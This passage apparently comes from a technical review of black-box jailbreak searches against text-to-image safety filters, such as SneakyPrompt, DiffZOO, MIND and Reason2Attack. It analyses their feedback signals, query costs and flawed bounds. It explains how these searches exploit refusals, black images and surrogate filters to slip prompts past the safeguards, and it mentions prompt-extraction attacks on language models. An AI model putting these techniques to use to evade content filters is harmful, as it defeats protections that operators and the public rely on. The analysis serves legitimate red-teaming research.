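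DiffZOO also used far more queries than DiffZOO-Lite. With the reported settings, each can try up to 48 candidates per target. DiffZOO makes up to 1,920 further queries to estimate slopes if each pair of queries serves all the probabilities at once, and would need many times more to estimate each probability separately. The nudity tests took an average of 40.3 hours with DiffZOO and 2.2 hours with DiffZOO-Lite, and Dang and colleagues acknowledge the long query time as a limitation.

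The comparison therefore shows how much the slope estimates help when their queries aren't counted, but not whether they are a better use of those queries than random sampling. With the same 1,920 queries, random sampling could have tested more candidates and would probably have found more successes, though these results don't show whether it would have caught up.

Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PIXJAIL*, built a system that reproduces published attacks. Their reproduction of DiffZOO had a success rate of 59.6%, close to the 59% in the original paper, which makes a simple error in the original figure less likely. However, they reproduced only the full version, so the evidence for how much the slope estimates help still comes from the original paper's comparison.

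### A tiny step magnifies the noise

The two-point formula works well when the same input always gives the same score. In DiffZOO, the same probabilities can produce different prompts, and the same prompt can produce different images because the generator starts from random noise. If this randomness is independent across the two queries, it does not cancel out when the scores are subtracted.

Suppose each score has random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The difference between two independent scores then has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, and dividing by $2d$ gives

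$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{2}}{2d}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}\,d}.$$

A smaller step makes the estimate more accurate on a smooth function but increases the effect of noise. The table shows both effects for $L(z)=z^4$ with a noise level of 0.1, at $z=1$, where the true slope is 4.

| Step $d$ | Error without noise | Standard deviation due to noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004 | 7.1 |
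| 0.001 | 0.000004 | 71 |
| 0.00001 | Less than 0.000000001 | 7,071 |

DiffZOO uses a step of 0.00001 multiplied by a random draw from a normal distribution, so the last row gives the typical scale. Draws closer to zero make the noise worse. Dang and colleagues do not make this calculation, and the noise level of 0.1 is an assumption, though a modest one for a loss that ranges from 0 to 1.41.

The real slopes are much smaller than this noise. None can be steeper than 1.41, because raising a replacement probability from 0 to 1 changes the average loss by at most that much, and the change is linear. DiffZOO uses 192 pairs of queries for each update. Averaging over that many would reduce the noise from about 7,071 to about 510, still several hundred times the largest possible slope. Reducing it to 1 would take about 50 million pairs.

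A common remedy is to use the same random draw for both queries, as *High-Probability Guarantees for Random Zeroth-Order (Stochastic) Gradient Descent* (2026) does for noisy functions. This cancels the noise, but such a tiny step rarely changes the prompt. If the program moves the probability of replacing "sofa" from 0.29999 to 0.30001 and uses the same random number for both, the decision to replace the word changes in only about one of every 50,000 draws. Otherwise the two prompts are identical, and if the generator also starts from the same noise, the estimated slope is exactly zero.

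Dang and colleagues do not say whether the two queries share their random draws, but either way, one estimate contains very little information about which direction to move. They update the probabilities with Adam, a standard method that rescales each update according to the size of recent estimates. This prevents an estimate of 7,000 from pushing a probability straight to 0 or 1, but it cannot correct an estimate with the wrong sign.

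This makes DiffZOO's consistent lead over DiffZOO-Lite puzzling. The actual noise may be much lower than 0.1, or the code may differ from the published formula. Part of the lead might also come from DiffZOO keeping its adjusted probabilities from one batch to the next, while DiffZOO-Lite starts each batch with new ones.

### Two blocked requests look the same

Blocked requests cause a separate problem, which averaging cannot fix. Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PLA*, describe it in their own zeroth-order attack. They train a small neural network to guide a language model that writes the prompts, and they estimate slopes for the network's parameters. Their loss compares the returned picture with the target text and with a reference picture from an unfiltered surrogate model:

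$$L=[1-\cos(\text{target text},\text{picture})]+[1-\cos(\text{reference},\text{picture})].$$

The cosines are CLIP similarities. For the cat-and-dog filter, suppose that a black image has a similarity of 0.15 to the target text and 0.05 to a reference picture of a cat on a sofa. Its loss is $0.85+0.95=1.80$. If the filter blocks both prompts in a pair, the searcher receives two black images and the estimate is

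$$\frac{1.80-1.80}{2d}=0.$$

The search is on a plateau, like the one SneakyPrompt's flat penalty creates, and has not necessarily reached a good point.

If only one of the two prompts passes, the estimate can be very informative. A returned picture of a cat might have similarities of 0.28 and 0.80, giving a loss of 0.92, so the program would move towards the prompt that passed. At low pass rates, however, the filter usually blocks both prompts. If each prompt passes 20% of the time, independently of the other, the filter blocks both in 64% of pairs. This rises to about 90% at a pass rate of 5% and about 98% at 1%. The real proportions would probably be higher because the two prompts usually resemble each other.

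Lyu and colleagues reduce the problem by using earlier estimates when a new one is zero, and by restarting when the search has no useful estimate to begin with. They compared their full method with ordinary two-point estimation, which kept the restarts but did not use earlier estimates. They ran both on SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, with safety filters. They gave each prompt four attempts and counted it as a success if any picture passed the filter with unsafe content.

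| Method | Violence | Nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.7% | 95.4% |
| Ordinary two-point estimate, with restarts | 52.9% | 58.4% |
| Full method without restarts | 70.1% | 78.3% |

Using earlier estimates made a difference of 37 to 39 points. Flat slopes plausibly explain much of this, but earlier estimates can also help by averaging out noise when the new slope is not zero. Lyu and colleagues do not report how often both replies were black, so the results cannot separate the two effects.

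DiffZOO mostly avoids this problem because Dang and colleagues tested it on models that suppress a concept but still return a picture for every prompt, so the detector always has an image to score. When they added an image filter, they seem to have applied it after the search, to the pictures from finished attack prompts. They used open versions of the commercial systems partly because live services might have refused some queries, making direct measurement impractical.

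In a later test, Sheng and colleagues measured a 0.0% success rate for DiffZOO on OpenAI's closed model GPT-image-2, compared with 63.0% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They could record the closed model's safety response only as blocked or not blocked. Flat slopes might have contributed to the failure, but the result may simply reflect stronger safeguards, since all eleven attacks they tested on GPT-image-2 had success rates below 4%, including several that do not estimate slopes.

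### Finding a boundary with one bit at a time

Attacks on image classifiers show that a search can recover graded information from one-bit replies. In a label-only attack, the searcher sees the label the classifier gives a picture, such as "cat", but not the classifier's confidence, and tries to change the label while altering the picture as little as possible.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2018) proposed an early method of this kind, the Boundary Attack. It starts with a picture that already has the wrong label and moves it gradually towards the original picture. At each step it tries a small random change and keeps it only if the label is still wrong. The classifier gives one bit per query, but the searcher can also measure the exact distance to the original and try to reduce it.

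*HopSkipJumpAttack*, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2020), adds an estimate of direction. It first locates the decision boundary, where the label changes, by repeatedly halving an interval. Suppose a searcher blends a photo of a cat with a photo of an empty sofa, and the label changes from "cat" to "sofa" when the blend is 62% sofa. A blend of 50% sofa is labeled "cat" and a blend of 75% is labeled "sofa", so the boundary is between them. Queries at 62.5%, 56.25% and 59.375% narrow it to between 59.375% and 62.5%. After ten queries, each with a one-bit reply, the searcher knows the boundary's position to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

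The program then makes many small random changes to the picture at the boundary. Some produce the label "cat" and others "sofa". It adds up the changes that led to "sofa", subtracts those that led to "cat" and divides by the number of queries:

$$\text{direction}\approx\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} y_b\,u_b,$$

where $u_b$ is a random change and $y_b$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the label. The result points roughly straight across the boundary, towards "sofa". This works because small changes near the boundary produce both labels. Far from the boundary, every change would produce the same label and the sum would contain only random noise. The program moves in the estimated direction and then halves intervals again to return to the boundary at a point closer to the original picture.

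This procedure is poorly suited to prompts. A searcher can blend two pictures in any proportion, but a service that accepts only text has no input halfway between "cat" and "cushion". The searcher could turn a blocked prompt into an acceptable one by changing a word at a time and look for the point where it starts to pass, which takes about four queries for a ten-word prompt. However, this locates the boundary only to within one word, and changing that word may move the prompt from well inside the forbidden region to well outside it. Changing the words in a different order could also give a different result.

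Small changes are less likely to preserve meaning in a prompt than in an image. A slightly altered photo of a cat still looks like a cat, so pixel distance is a reasonable measure of how much of the original remains. But changing one letter turns "a cat" into "a car", so a search that stayed as close as possible to the original wording could still lose the subject.

Image generation is random, so the same prompt may pass an image filter once and fail the next time. One misleading reply can send an interval search into the wrong half. The searcher can repeat each query and compare pass rates, which, unlike individual replies, can change smoothly as the program adjusts its probabilities. But if a small adjustment raises the pass rate from 10% to 15%, the searcher needs about 350 queries at each setting for the difference to be twice its standard error. Checking one direction therefore takes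 about 700 queries, while SneakyPrompt allows 60 rounds for an entire search.

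## The case that coarse feedback is what holds the search back

A search that learns one bit per query may need about 700 queries to check a single direction of change, so an obvious remedy is to learn more from each reply. Yang and colleagues argue in the MIND paper (July 2026) that most existing searches explore inefficiently because they learn too little from each reply. Cao, Miao and colleagues had already built a search on a similar idea in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (2025). They describe the feedback from image generators as often "labeled and coarse-grained", and they use a set of rules to turn it into finer comparisons.

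### Different failures need different changes

Suppose the target prompt is "a cat asleep on a sofa" and three attempts fail:

- The text filter refuses the prompt because it contains the word "cat".
- The prompt passes, but the image filter detects a cat in the picture and returns a black square.
- Neither filter reacts, but the developers have suppressed cats in the generator, so it draws an empty sofa.

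Someone who looked at the replies would adjust the prompt differently for each kind of failure, but a program that records only "failure" can't adapt to the kind of failure. SneakyPrompt, for example, lets its policy replace one more word after several blocks in a row, regardless of which filter caused them.

One bit of feedback also doesn't show which part of the prompt caused a refusal. A searcher can find a single trigger word by repeatedly halving the prompt, but a refusal that mentions cats, for example, identifies the problem at once.

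Yang and colleagues therefore treat the attack as a problem of inference. They describe it as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting in a situation that one can't fully see. The attacker can't see what the service's defence forbids, how strict it is, or whether it relies more on checking text or images. The program uses each reply as evidence to update its estimate of the defence, then uses that estimate to choose the next prompts.

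### How MIND ranks the replies

MIND sorts each reply into one of five kinds and gives it a reward. In the table, $P$ is the detector's probability that the picture contains forbidden content (here a cat or a dog), $S$ is the CLIP similarity to the target prompt, and $\tau$ is the similarity threshold for a match. The examples use $\tau = 0.26$.

| Reply | Reward | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
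| Refusal in words | $0$ | Any refusal | 0 |
| Black or blurred image | $0.01$ | Any blocked image | 0.01 |
| Sanitised image | $0.5\,S$ | An empty sofa, $S=0.20$ | 0.10 |
| Unsafe image off the subject | $0.5+0.5\,P-\max(0,\tau-S)$ | A dog in a garden, $P=0.8$, $S=0.18$ | 0.82 |
| Success | $1+P\,S$ | A cat asleep on a sofa, $P=0.8$, $S=0.29$ | 1.23 |

The order of outcomes roughly follows how far each request got. A refused prompt never reached the generator, while a black image suggests that the prompt passed the text filter and the generator drew something. An evolutionary search can use this order to keep a prompt that reached the image filter and drop one that did not, whereas success-or-failure feedback would score both as failures.

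However, two failures of the same kind still get the same score if no picture comes back. If the service returned black images for the blocked candidates A to D in the earlier example, MIND would give each of them 0.01, although D was much closer to passing than A. Its five kinds show what sort of obstacle stopped a prompt, but not how close the prompt came to passing.

Ranking candidates by reward can also mislead the search. Candidate D is almost past the filter and its picture contains a cat, but it receives a reward of only 0.01. A prompt that produces a picture of an empty sofa receives ten times as much, so the search would keep that prompt even though it no longer produces a cat.

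### MIND's running estimate of the defence

The reward ranks prompts after the service has replied. MIND also keeps what Yang and colleagues call a defence profile to help write new prompts. The profile contains three numbers between 0 and 1 for how far the service relies on image checks rather than text checks, how strict it is overall, and how likely changes to a prompt are to lose its meaning. It also lists concepts, each with an estimated probability of triggering a block.

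After a text refusal or a sanitised image, a language model names the concept most likely to be responsible and gives its confidence $c$. MIND then raises the estimate $g$ for that concept:

$$g \leftarrow g+\eta\,(1-g)\,c,$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate, set to 0.3 in the experiments. If the estimate for "cat" starts at 0.5 and the language model blames cats with confidence 0.8, the estimate rises to 0.62. A second refusal with the same diagnosis raises it to 0.71. After a black image, MIND instead increases its estimate of how much the service relies on image checks. A language model turns the profile into written advice for the model that rewrites the prompts, and MIND looks up prompts that worked against services with similar profiles.

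MIND is meant to recover two facts that success-or-failure feedback hides. Separating text refusals from blocked images suggests which filter acted, and the list of concepts suggests what triggered it. But blocked images don't change the estimate for any concept, so MIND has no published rule for learning which part of a prompt led to a blocked image.

Yang and colleagues call the rule an approximate Bayesian update, but as printed it can raise an estimate and never lower it. If the language model wrongly attributes a refusal to "sofa" with confidence 0.4, the estimate for "sofa" rises from 0.5 to 0.56. It stays at 0.56 even if the next ten prompts with a sofa all pass, whereas a Bayesian estimate would fall after each pass. The program may contain a correction that the paper leaves out, but without one, mistaken suspicions accumulate in the profile.

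Yang and colleagues checked the profile in two ways. They first tested whether it identified each of six defences after one round of the search. Recall, the share of cases in which the profile named a defence that was present, ranged from 82% to 98%. This is good evidence that the type of defence could be identified from the replies in their tests. It is weaker evidence of MIND's ability to make inferences, because a text refusal or a black image is almost enough on its own to identify the defence. Yang and colleagues do not report how often the profile named a defence that was absent.

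Yang and colleagues also corrupted some of the language model's diagnoses. With 20% noise, MIND's success rate against a text classifier fell from 88.4% to 84.2%, a difference of four prompts out of 95. This could mean that the profile tolerates mistakes, as they interpret it, or that the diagnoses contributed little. Corrupting all of the diagnoses would have helped to separate the two explanations.

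### Preferences instead of rewards

Cao and colleagues use the image generator's replies to train the language model that rewrites the prompts. The model writes 30 versions of each target prompt. A program sends them to the generator and sorts the replies into rejections, safe pictures and unsafe pictures. It then compares the versions in pairs and fine-tunes the model with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred version in each pair more likely and the other less likely. The fine-tuned model writes new versions, and the cycle repeats.

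When Cao and colleagues choose between two versions, an unsafe picture beats a rejection or a safe picture, and between two pictures of the same type, the one with the higher score wins. They deliberately have no rule for comparing a rejection with a safe picture. A rejected request produced nothing useful, but the rejection suggests that the picture would have contained the forbidden content, which is partly what the searcher wants. In the cat example, they would leave candidate D and the empty sofa unranked, whereas MIND ranks the sofa higher. Both methods are meant to distinguish between failures, but they differ on how to rank them.

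The score for pictures addresses a weakness of CLIP similarity. A picture of a cat on a sofa resembles a cat in a garden because both contain a cat, and it resembles an empty sofa because both contain a sofa. One similarity figure cannot show which part matches. Cao and colleagues therefore train a small model to split a picture's CLIP embedding into two parts, one that measures the forbidden content and one that describes everything else. The training data are pairs of pictures from versions of the same target prompt, one safe and one unsafe. The model learns to rank the unsafe picture higher on the first part and to give both nearly the same second part. The final score is

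$$\text{forbidden content}+2\times\text{similarity of everything else to reference pictures},$$

with reference pictures from an unfiltered model.

The language model can learn from these comparisons before it has succeeded with a given target. Suppose the service rejects 24 of the 30 versions and returns a safe picture for the other six. With success-or-failure feedback, all 30 count as failures, so no pair has a preferred member. Cao and colleagues' rules can rank the six pictures, which gives 15 pairs for training. The other 420 of the 435 possible pairs remain unranked, including every pair of rejections, however close one of them was to passing.

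On 18 of 19 defended systems tested with sexual prompts, Cao and colleagues' method had a higher success rate than every other attack they tried. Against a word list, for example, 81.0% of its pictures contained nudity, compared with 29.3% for SneakyPrompt. On 94 prompts it had not seen, and without further training, it succeeded 37.9% of the time against Stable Diffusion's image checker, while SneakyPrompt succeeded 15.5% of the time after a fresh search for each prompt.

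These results show that a program can learn a lot from replies, but they do not isolate the effect of finer feedback. Cao and colleagues' method, like JailFuzzer but unlike SneakyPrompt, carries what it learns from one target prompt to the next. With 95 target prompts, a single round could take 2,850 queries. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that training takes more time and queries than the other methods, but argue that this is worthwhile when there are many new prompts to test.

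### How many bits a reply can carry

Information theory offers a way to measure what a search loses by recording only success or failure. The entropy of a reply is the average amount of information it carries, in bits. If the possible replies have probabilities $p_1,p_2,\dots$, the entropy is

$$H=\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{1}{p_i}.$$

A success-or-failure reply carries little information when the searcher could have predicted it. If 1% of attempts succeed, a failure carries only 0.014 bits. A success carries 6.6 bits but is rare, so the average reply carries 0.081 bits.

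Suppose, as an invented example, that out of every 100 attempts, 45 end in a text refusal, 30 in a black image, 20 in a sanitised image, four in an unsafe image off the subject and one in a success. A search that records all five outcomes gets up to 1.76 bits per query, almost 22 times as much as one that records only success or failure. The table shows other ways of recording the same attempts.

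| What the search records | Proportions | Entropy per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 1%, 99% | 0.08 bits |
| A picture or a block | 25%, 75% | 0.81 bits |
| Cao and colleagues' three types | 5%, 20%, 75% | 0.99 bits |
| MIND's five kinds | 1%, 4%, 20%, 30%, 45% | 1.76 bits |

The second row weakens the case against older searches. SneakyPrompt's default version already distinguishes a picture from a block and scores the pictures, so it gets far more than 0.08 bits. Most of what MIND adds comes from distinguishing a text refusal from a black image, which accounts for 0.73 of its 1.76 bits. If the service returned the same blank for both, MIND's total would fall to 1.03 bits.

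The searcher can also learn more from one-bit replies by choosing test prompts that have an even chance of passing, because each reply then carries a full bit. The interval searches against image classifiers work this way. Replies are least informative when a program sends only prompts meant to succeed and nearly all of them fail.

Entropy is only a ceiling on useful information. If a service chose at random among four ways of wording a refusal, each refusal would carry two more bits, and none of them would help the searcher. Mutual information leaves out this kind of noise. With $Z$ for the reply and $T$ for what the searcher wants to find out, it is

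$$I(Z;T)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid T),$$

where the last term is the entropy that would remain in the reply even if the searcher already knew $T$. In the example of the random refusals, all of the extra entropy is in that last term. Nobody has measured the mutual information between MIND's five kinds of reply and the best next prompt, so 1.76 bits is the most it could be under the invented proportions.

### A hidden string of 20 bits

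Replies that contain the right information can greatly reduce the number of guesses a search needs. Suppose a program has to find a hidden string of 20 zeros and ones, which has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possibilities. If each reply indicates only whether the whole string is right, every wrong guess rules out just one possibility. The program then needs about 524,000 guesses on average, however cleverly it chooses them.

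If each reply gives the number of matching bits, 21 guesses are always enough. The program starts with any guess and then changes one bit at a time, keeping changes that raise the number of matches and undoing those that lower it. After testing 19 bits this way, it can work out the last one from the total, so its 21st guess is correct if no earlier one was.

A closer analogy to MIND would have two filters. The first checks the first ten bits, and if it accepts them, the second checks the other ten. Suppose the reply reveals only which filter rejected a guess. The program can then find the first ten bits in about 512 guesses on average, and the other ten in about 512 more. Knowing which filter rejected each guess reduces the average total from about 524,000 guesses to about 1,000.

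In a real prompt, changing one word to satisfy a text filter also changes the picture, so a searcher can't solve one half and then leave it alone. The example shows how large the gain could be if the obstacles were independent, and why the content of a reply matters more than its size. The number of matching bits is useful because it measures distance from the answer, which MIND's five kinds do not.

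### What happened with language models

In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) compared different amounts of feedback in attacks on language models. They tested seven models on three tasks: getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions, getting it to produce harmful text, and recovering articles it had been trained to forget. The attacks could use the text of the answer alone, the text with logits (the numerical scores behind each word), the text with the model's visible reasoning, or all three.

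With the answer alone, attacks needed about a thousand queries. Adding logits reduced this to about a hundred, and showing the reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. Each attack could make at most 2,000 queries.

Kaneko and Baldwin estimated how many bits of information about success each reply gave and plotted this against the number of queries on logarithmic scales. For attacks that adapted to the replies, the slopes for the seven models were between −1.03 and −0.97. A slope of −1 means that doubling the information per reply halves the number of queries. Attacks that only paraphrased a request until it worked had slopes between −0.32 and 0.26, which makes sense because they didn't use the extra signals.

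This is some of the best evidence that richer feedback can save queries, since the same attack algorithms ran with more and with less of it. But the signals differ from those of an image service. Logits give every attempt a graded score, even a failed one, much like the number of matching bits in the hidden string, whereas a label such as "text refusal" or "black image" gives no such score.

The comparison also changed how the attacks worked. One of them, GCG, changes a prompt to make words of acceptance more likely and words of refusal less likely. When logits were available, it could read these probabilities from the reply instead of estimating them by sampling answers. If those samples count as queries, part of the reduction in queries comes from needing fewer of them to measure the same probabilities. That is a benefit of graded feedback, but a different one from learning why an attempt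 failed.

The estimates of information are harder to interpret. Kaneko and Baldwin define success as something the attacker computes from the model's reply. Under that definition, the text of the reply determines whether the attempt succeeded, and logits cannot add information about it. Yet they report that logits or visible reasoning add about half a bit per query. The difference might come from the neural network that made the estimates, or they may have applied the success label to something other than that reply. Their university, MBZUAI, also cautions in its summary, *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), that the estimates are approximations. The query counts are stronger evidence because they do not depend on these estimates.

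### A theorem that fails on a simple question

Kaneko and Baldwin also present a theorem that seems to explain the pattern. Let $I$ be the most information that one reply can give about the target $T$, and let $e$ be the allowed chance of error. They state that any attack needs at least

$$\frac{\log_2(1/e)}{I}$$

queries. This would be a powerful tool for the case against coarse feedback, because it would turn every ratio of bits into a ratio of queries. As printed, however, it is wrong.

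If a service is equally likely to block or allow pictures of cats, and one query always reveals which, then a single one-bit reply answers the question. For an error of 1%, however, the formula gives $\log_2 100=6.6$, so it requires at least seven queries.

The formula also fails when replies are noisy. If replies are independent and each is right 90% of the time, each reply carries 0.53 bits. The formula then gives a minimum of 13 queries for an error of 1%. But a searcher who sends the same query five times and takes the majority answer will be wrong only 0.86% of the time.

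The mistake is in the last steps of the proof. Kaneko and Baldwin start from Fano's inequality, a standard result that connects the chance of error to the information a searcher has. With $H(T)$ for the uncertainty at the start and $U(e)$ for the most that can remain when the chance of error is $e$, it implies that $N$ queries must satisfy

$$N\,I\ge H(T)-U(e).$$

They then say that $U(e)$ is less than $\log_2(1/e)$ and conclude that $N\,I\ge\log_2(1/e)$, which does not follow. For the question about cats, $H(T)$ is one bit and $U(0.01)$ is 0.08 bits, so the correct requirement is the difference, 0.92 bits, which one truthful reply satisfies.

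The theorem and its proof are the same in the October 2025 preprint and in the version Kaneko and Baldwin published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. *Spore* (2026), a paper about extracting private data from language models, reuses the formula without correcting it.

A similar logarithm appears in sound results, but there $e$ is the distance between an estimate and the true value. *Query Complexity of Bayesian Private Learning* (2019) also uses Fano's inequality and finds that the number of queries grows with $\log(1/e)$ in this sense. The interval search for a classifier's decision boundary follows the same pattern, since each reply halves the remaining range. In Kaneko and Baldwin's main theorem, $e$ is the probability of being wrong, which does not affect the number of queries in the same way.

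### The bound that does hold

Kaneko and Baldwin also print a valid bound for targets with many possible values. If there are $K$ equally likely possibilities, and the replies are independent once the target is fixed, the number of queries must be at least

$$\frac{(1-e)\log_2K-1}{I}.$$

The numerator is roughly the number of bits needed to identify the target, with an allowance for error. For $K=2^{20}$ and $e=0.1$, it is $0.9\times20-1=17$ bits. At 0.081 bits per reply, the searcher needs at least about 210 queries. At 1.76 bits, the minimum is 10. Recording only whether a picture came back gives 0.81 bits per reply and a minimum of 21 queries, so most of the reduction from 210 to 10 doesn't require knowing which filter acted.

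We can check the bound against the hidden string example. The first yes-or-no reply about the whole string carries only 0.00002 bits, and the bound gives a minimum of about 831,000 guesses. A program needs about 944,000 guesses to find the string with 90% probability, so the bound is correct and fairly close.

These minimums are much less certain for an image generator. The figure of 210 is based on a success rate that stays at 1%, but a working search will raise that rate. At a success rate of 10%, even a success-or-failure reply carries 0.47 bits. The figure of 10 applies only in the best case, where all 1.76 bits are useful.

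The bound also applies to a harder task than the searcher's: identifying one target out of a million, when any prompt that passes and shows the right picture will do. If 1% of attempts succeed independently, a program that learns nothing will succeed after 100 queries on average and has a 90% chance of success within 230. Better feedback can improve on that, but the ratio of 22 between the two entropies doesn't predict by how much. In MIND's comparison, replacing the detailed judge with binary signals raised the average from 14.3 queries to 23.4, a factor of 1.6.

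## The case that good starting guesses matter more than feedback

A better first guess could save far more queries than the factor of 1.6 in MIND's comparison. If one guess in five works instead of one in a hundred, a program that uses no feedback needs a twentieth of the queries. On this rival view, searches such as SneakyPrompt are slow mainly because they start from poor guesses, and feedback adds little once a language model writes good ones.

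### How far blind repetition goes

Suppose a program draws prompts from some source, such as a language model that rewords the target. If each draw succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened before, the average number of attempts is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1}=\frac{1}{p}.$$

| Chance that one attempt works | Average attempts | Chance of success within six | Most that feedback could save |
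|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 6% | 99 attempts |
| 5% | 20 | 26% | 19 attempts |
| 20% | 5 | 74% | 4 attempts |
| 60% | 1.7 | 99.6% | 0.7 attempts |

The last column follows because even a perfect search has to make one query. When guesses succeed 1% of the time, learning why an attempt failed can save many queries, but at 20% it can save only four on average.

The 20-bit string example made feedback seem more important than starting guesses because only one string was correct and the searcher had no reason to think any string more likely than another. Neither assumption suits image prompts. Many descriptions lead to a picture of a cat on a sofa, and a language model trained on ordinary writing can produce many of them. If a fifth of all the strings had been correct, random guessing would have taken five attempts on average, and the searcher would not have needed a count of matching bits.

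The $1/p$ argument has a weak assumption of its own, which is that $p$ stays the same for every target and every attempt. Suppose half the targets have a 39% chance per attempt and the other half have 1%. The average chance is still 20%, but the average number of attempts is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{0.39}+\frac{1}{0.01}\right)\approx 51,$$

not five. Nearly all of those attempts go on the hard targets, where feedback could still save up to 99 queries each. A high average success rate therefore doesn't settle the matter. It also matters how the successes are spread.

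### Guesses made without contacting the generator

An early result seemed to strongly favour good guesses. In *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite each unsafe prompt, then sent the result to the target without any search. They reported an average success rate of 91.5% across six image generators, including 72% on DALL·E 3, compared with an average of about 54% for SneakyPrompt. Rewriting took 5.5 seconds per prompt, and SneakyPrompt took 278 seconds.

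But these are bypass rates, since "success" meant only that the prompt got past the detector. On one of the six generators, SDXL, all five attacks in the comparison scored 100%, which suggests that it had almost no filtering to bypass.

Later papers re-tested the method and counted an attack as successful only if it also produced an unsafe picture. *Reason2Attack* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reported a 13% success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a text filter and an image filter. *JANUS* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) reported 2.1% on DALL·E 3, and *Mind the Gap* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) reported 20% on GPT-image-2. The stricter definition explains only part of the drop, because in the *JANUS* test only 7% of the prompts passed DALL·E 3's text filter, compared with the 72% that Huang and colleagues had reported. The service may have changed, and the test prompts were different.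 *JANUS* also used a small open language model to write the prompts, while Huang and colleagues had used GPT-4o, so the guesses may have been worse.

Reason2Attack contains better evidence for the rival view, though Zhang and colleagues present it only as a baseline. They gave an open language model six attempts at each of 400 target prompts, with no special training and no feedback between attempts, and it succeeded on 49% of the prompts. SneakyPrompt, a reinforcement-learning search that could see the replies, did only slightly better on the same filtered system, succeeding on 52% with about 21 queries per target. (The printed average is 26.6 queries, but the figures for the four categories behind it average 20.6.)

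### Training the first guess

Reason2Attack then trains this language model in two stages. The model first learns to imitate 400 worked examples of successful rewriting. Next, it writes eight prompts for each training target, and reinforcement learning makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

Training starts with worked examples because the reward is sparse. Only complete success earns a reward, so when all eight attempts fail, they all score zero, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from them. If each prompt has a 1% chance of success, all eight fail 92% of the time. At 20%, all eight fail 17% of the time. A good starting point therefore helps by making success-or-failure feedback more informative, not by making it unnecessary.

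Zhang and colleagues also replace the success-only reward with a graded one. Apart from a requirement that the model write out its reasoning, the reward is

$$0.2\times[\text{short enough}]+0.8\times[\text{passed}]+m,$$

where each bracket is 1 or 0. The last term, $m$, is 1 if the picture's CLIP similarity to the target exceeds 0.26, and otherwise equals the similarity. In the cat example, a short prompt would score 0.2 if the filter blocked it. A prompt that returned an empty sofa with a similarity of 0.20 would score 1.2, and a cat asleep on a sofa with a similarity of 0.29 would score 2. Two blocked prompts of acceptable length still tie, as they do in SneakyPrompt.

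The results allow an unusually direct comparison of starting point and feedback, since the language model and the target system stay the same:

| Training | Success within six attempts | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 4.5 |
| Worked examples | 74% | 3.6 |
| Success-only reward | 74% | 3.3 |
| Graded reward | 87% | 2.6 |
| Worked examples, then graded reward | 90% | 2.5 |

Worked examples alone added 25 points, the same as the success-only reward, while the graded reward added 38. Adding the graded reward to worked examples gained another 16 points, but adding worked examples to the graded reward gained only three, which could easily be chance with 400 test prompts.

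This is some evidence against the rival view, but the table lacks the row that would test it best, which is worked examples followed by the success-only reward. If that combination also reached 90%, it would show that a good start had made graded feedback redundant. The worked examples also relied on feedback. Zhang and colleagues tested candidate prompts and kept only those that worked, so creating the "starting point" used one bit of feedback per attempt.

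The trained model's six attempts also test the $1/p$ argument, because it writes them without using the replies. The first attempt succeeds on about 60% of targets, and 90% are solved within six attempts, with an average of 2.5 queries. If every attempt had the same 60% chance, 99.6% would be solved within six, with an average of 1.7 queries. The targets left after the first attempt are harder than the rest, and a success rate of about 24% per attempt would account for the results of the next five. Repetition works well on most of these prompts, but the experiment doesn't show whether feedback would have helped with the remaining tenth.

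### Feedback that happens somewhere else

A method that uses few queries per target in testing can still have used many in training. According to the 2025 preprint of *Reason2Attack*, the reinforcement-learning stage used 2,490 training prompts. At eight attempts each, one pass through them takes 19,920 queries, or about 50 for each of the 400 test prompts. That is more than twice what SneakyPrompt used per target in total. With about 18 fewer queries per target, it would take roughly 1,100 targets to make up for the training queries.

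A searcher who trains on a local open model pays for computing time but sends only the last few prompts to the service. This helps a tester who is worried about fees or suspension, but the training queries still count in full when judging whether a search needs feedback.

Li and colleagues send the target no queries while building their prompts. They still run an evolutionary search, with a population of 20 and up to 50 generations, so it can score about a thousand candidates per target. The scores come from surrogate models. Two filters estimate how risky a prompt looks, and CLIP's text encoder measures how much of the original meaning remains. Riskier-looking candidates score lower, but risk stops affecting the score once the estimate falls below a set threshold.

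This is graded feedback that the real service doesn't provide, but it helps only as far as the surrogates resemble the hidden filter. That resemblance matters a lot. Li and colleagues repeated the search with one surrogate at a time and tested the prompts on two other filters, a small text classifier and one based on a language model.

| Surrogate used in the search | Passed the classifier | Passed the language-model filter |
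|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 80.00% | 10.67% |
| Language-model filter | 66.00% | 43.33% |
| Both | 75.33% | 49.33% |

Prompts that the search had fitted to a surrogate classifier passed another classifier 80% of the time, but a language-model filter blocked almost nine in ten of them. This is what one would expect if the search had learned the surrogate's boundary rather than a general way of writing acceptable prompts. Li and colleagues say that prompts fitted to a language-model surrogate show the reverse pattern, but this overstates the result, because those prompts passed the classifier more often than they passed the language-model filter.

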